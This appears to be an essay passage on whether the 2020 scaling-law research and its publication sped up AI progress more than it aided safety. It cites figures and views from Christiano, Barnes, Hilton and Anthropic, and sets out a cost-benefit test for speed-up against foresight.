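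Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, replied to Christiano in the 2021 session that if people worried about AI are right about its dangers, they are probably also right about some things that most of the field gets wrong about how AI will develop. A few people with that advantage could contribute as much as a much larger group. The scaling-law team fits this description well. Its members were a tiny fraction of AI researchers in 2019 but a large fraction of those prepared to act on the belief that a language model a hundred times bigger would be worth building.

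Their share was also larger at OpenAI, where it mattered most. In *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, Hilton (2022) estimated that it then had about 100 researchers working on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. He worked there, so he could count them better than outsiders could, although he divided them into groups only loosely.

Averages are a poor guide to unusual projects, as the argument's supporters partly recognize. The person who gave the ten-to-one figures thinks it plausible that people worried about safety substantially sped up AI, but through direct work on capabilities rather than through safety research. In his exchange with Habryka, Christiano likewise said that the big argument for negative impact comes from safety-motivated people helping to train language models, not from RLHF. His wild guess was that his own work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful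 AI forward by a few days. At 0.1 points a month, three days comes to 0.01 points. The people who led GPT-3 can't be excused by the same reasoning without a separate estimate of how much they sped up AI.

The more hopeful side of Barnes's point is that people who understand where AI is going can also choose better safety projects. Christiano recalls that he and Alec Radford tried RLHF on a small language model in mid-2017, and that Geoffrey Irving already considered language the most important domain for safety work. They chose the right subject early, but this was more than two years before the 2020 paper, so the scaling laws can't explain their choice.

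### Doing the research and publishing it

In March 2023, Anthropic said that it generally does not publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It defined such research as work that makes AI systems better at any sort of task, including work on making large language models more efficient. The company had trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research, and released Claude only after the gap between it and other companies' public models had narrowed.

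By this definition, the 2020 rule for dividing a compute budget was capabilities research, and several of Anthropic's founders had published it. They may have changed their minds after seeing how rivals reacted to GPT-3, or they may have had less say over publication at OpenAI. But in the same 2023 statement, Anthropic cites scaling laws as a reason to expect rapid progress and urges governments and others to prepare for it. If those laws had stayed secret, Anthropic would have had to ask the public to take its warning on trust.

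If OpenAI had kept the 2020 results private, its own safety staff, including Christiano, would still have had them, as would Ajeya Cotra and the other outsiders who had seen drafts. Academics, officials and independent forecasters would have had to wait for the graph in the GPT-3 paper. A participant in the debate about secrecy warned that silence makes it harder to win academics' support, and that academics had been important for policy.

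Without publication, competitors would have lost only a faulty allocation rule and four months' notice of the compute law. If publication brought dangerous AI forward by half a month, the harm, at 0.1 points a month, was 0.05 points, a twelfth of the 0.6 in the first example. Publishing therefore needed only a modest benefit to be worthwhile, and it probably had one. Doing the research at all is harder to defend, because OpenAI could use the results to justify a very large model even if nobody else read them.

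OpenAI could also have published the law relating compute to loss, which was mostly what forecasters needed, and withheld the allocation rule, which would have been more useful to a rival planning a training run. But this would have protected less than it seems to, because investors deciding whether to pay for a bigger model would also have wanted the law.

This calculation would change if OpenAI had also been willing to hide GPT-3. Hilton thought the model and the API had drawn much more attention to large language models and created "somewhat of a competitive spirit". He believed OpenAI had not predicted this, and that predicting it would have been hard but not impossible. In March 2026 he added a note to the post saying he no longer held many of its opinions. Keeping GPT-3 secret would have delayed rivals more than keeping the equations secret, but it would also have hidden the clearest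 public evidence of how quickly AI was improving.

### If the risk is low, or faster progress is good

In what Anthropic calls optimistic scenarios, existing safety methods are already close to sufficient, and a catastrophic safety failure is unlikely whatever Anthropic does. An extra month of preparation would then remove almost no risk, so both the speed-up and the foresight would have almost no effect on safety. The scaling laws would have to be judged like other industrial research, by what the products are worth and whom they harm.

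Someone who thinks that faster progress is good in itself should add its benefits to the left side of the test:

risk removed by foresight + months of speed-up × benefit of getting AI a month earlier > months of speed-up × risk removed by one more month of preparation

If getting AI's benefits a month earlier is worth more than having another month to prepare, the speed-up was an advantage, and the work was worth it even if nobody used it to prepare.

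Christiano's figures suggest that the benefit of getting advanced AI sooner can be close to the harm from the added risk. He notes that about 1 percent of people die each year, and that someone who cares mainly about people alive today might reasonably consider a year of the world's suffering as bad as a 1 percent loss in the chance of survival. If speeding up AI by a year lowers that chance by less than 1 percent, and advanced AI would end most of the suffering, hurrying could be justified. He does not accept this reasoning because he gives more weight to future generations, who would lose everything in a catastrophe but gain little from AI arriving a year sooner.

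Ellen thinks that controlling general AI well enough to keep it safe is probably impossible. He concludes that better forecasts and stronger models to study can't make it safe, and that no technical benefit can make up for even a short speed-up. On his assumptions, better forecasts would be valuable only if they persuaded people to stop building such systems.
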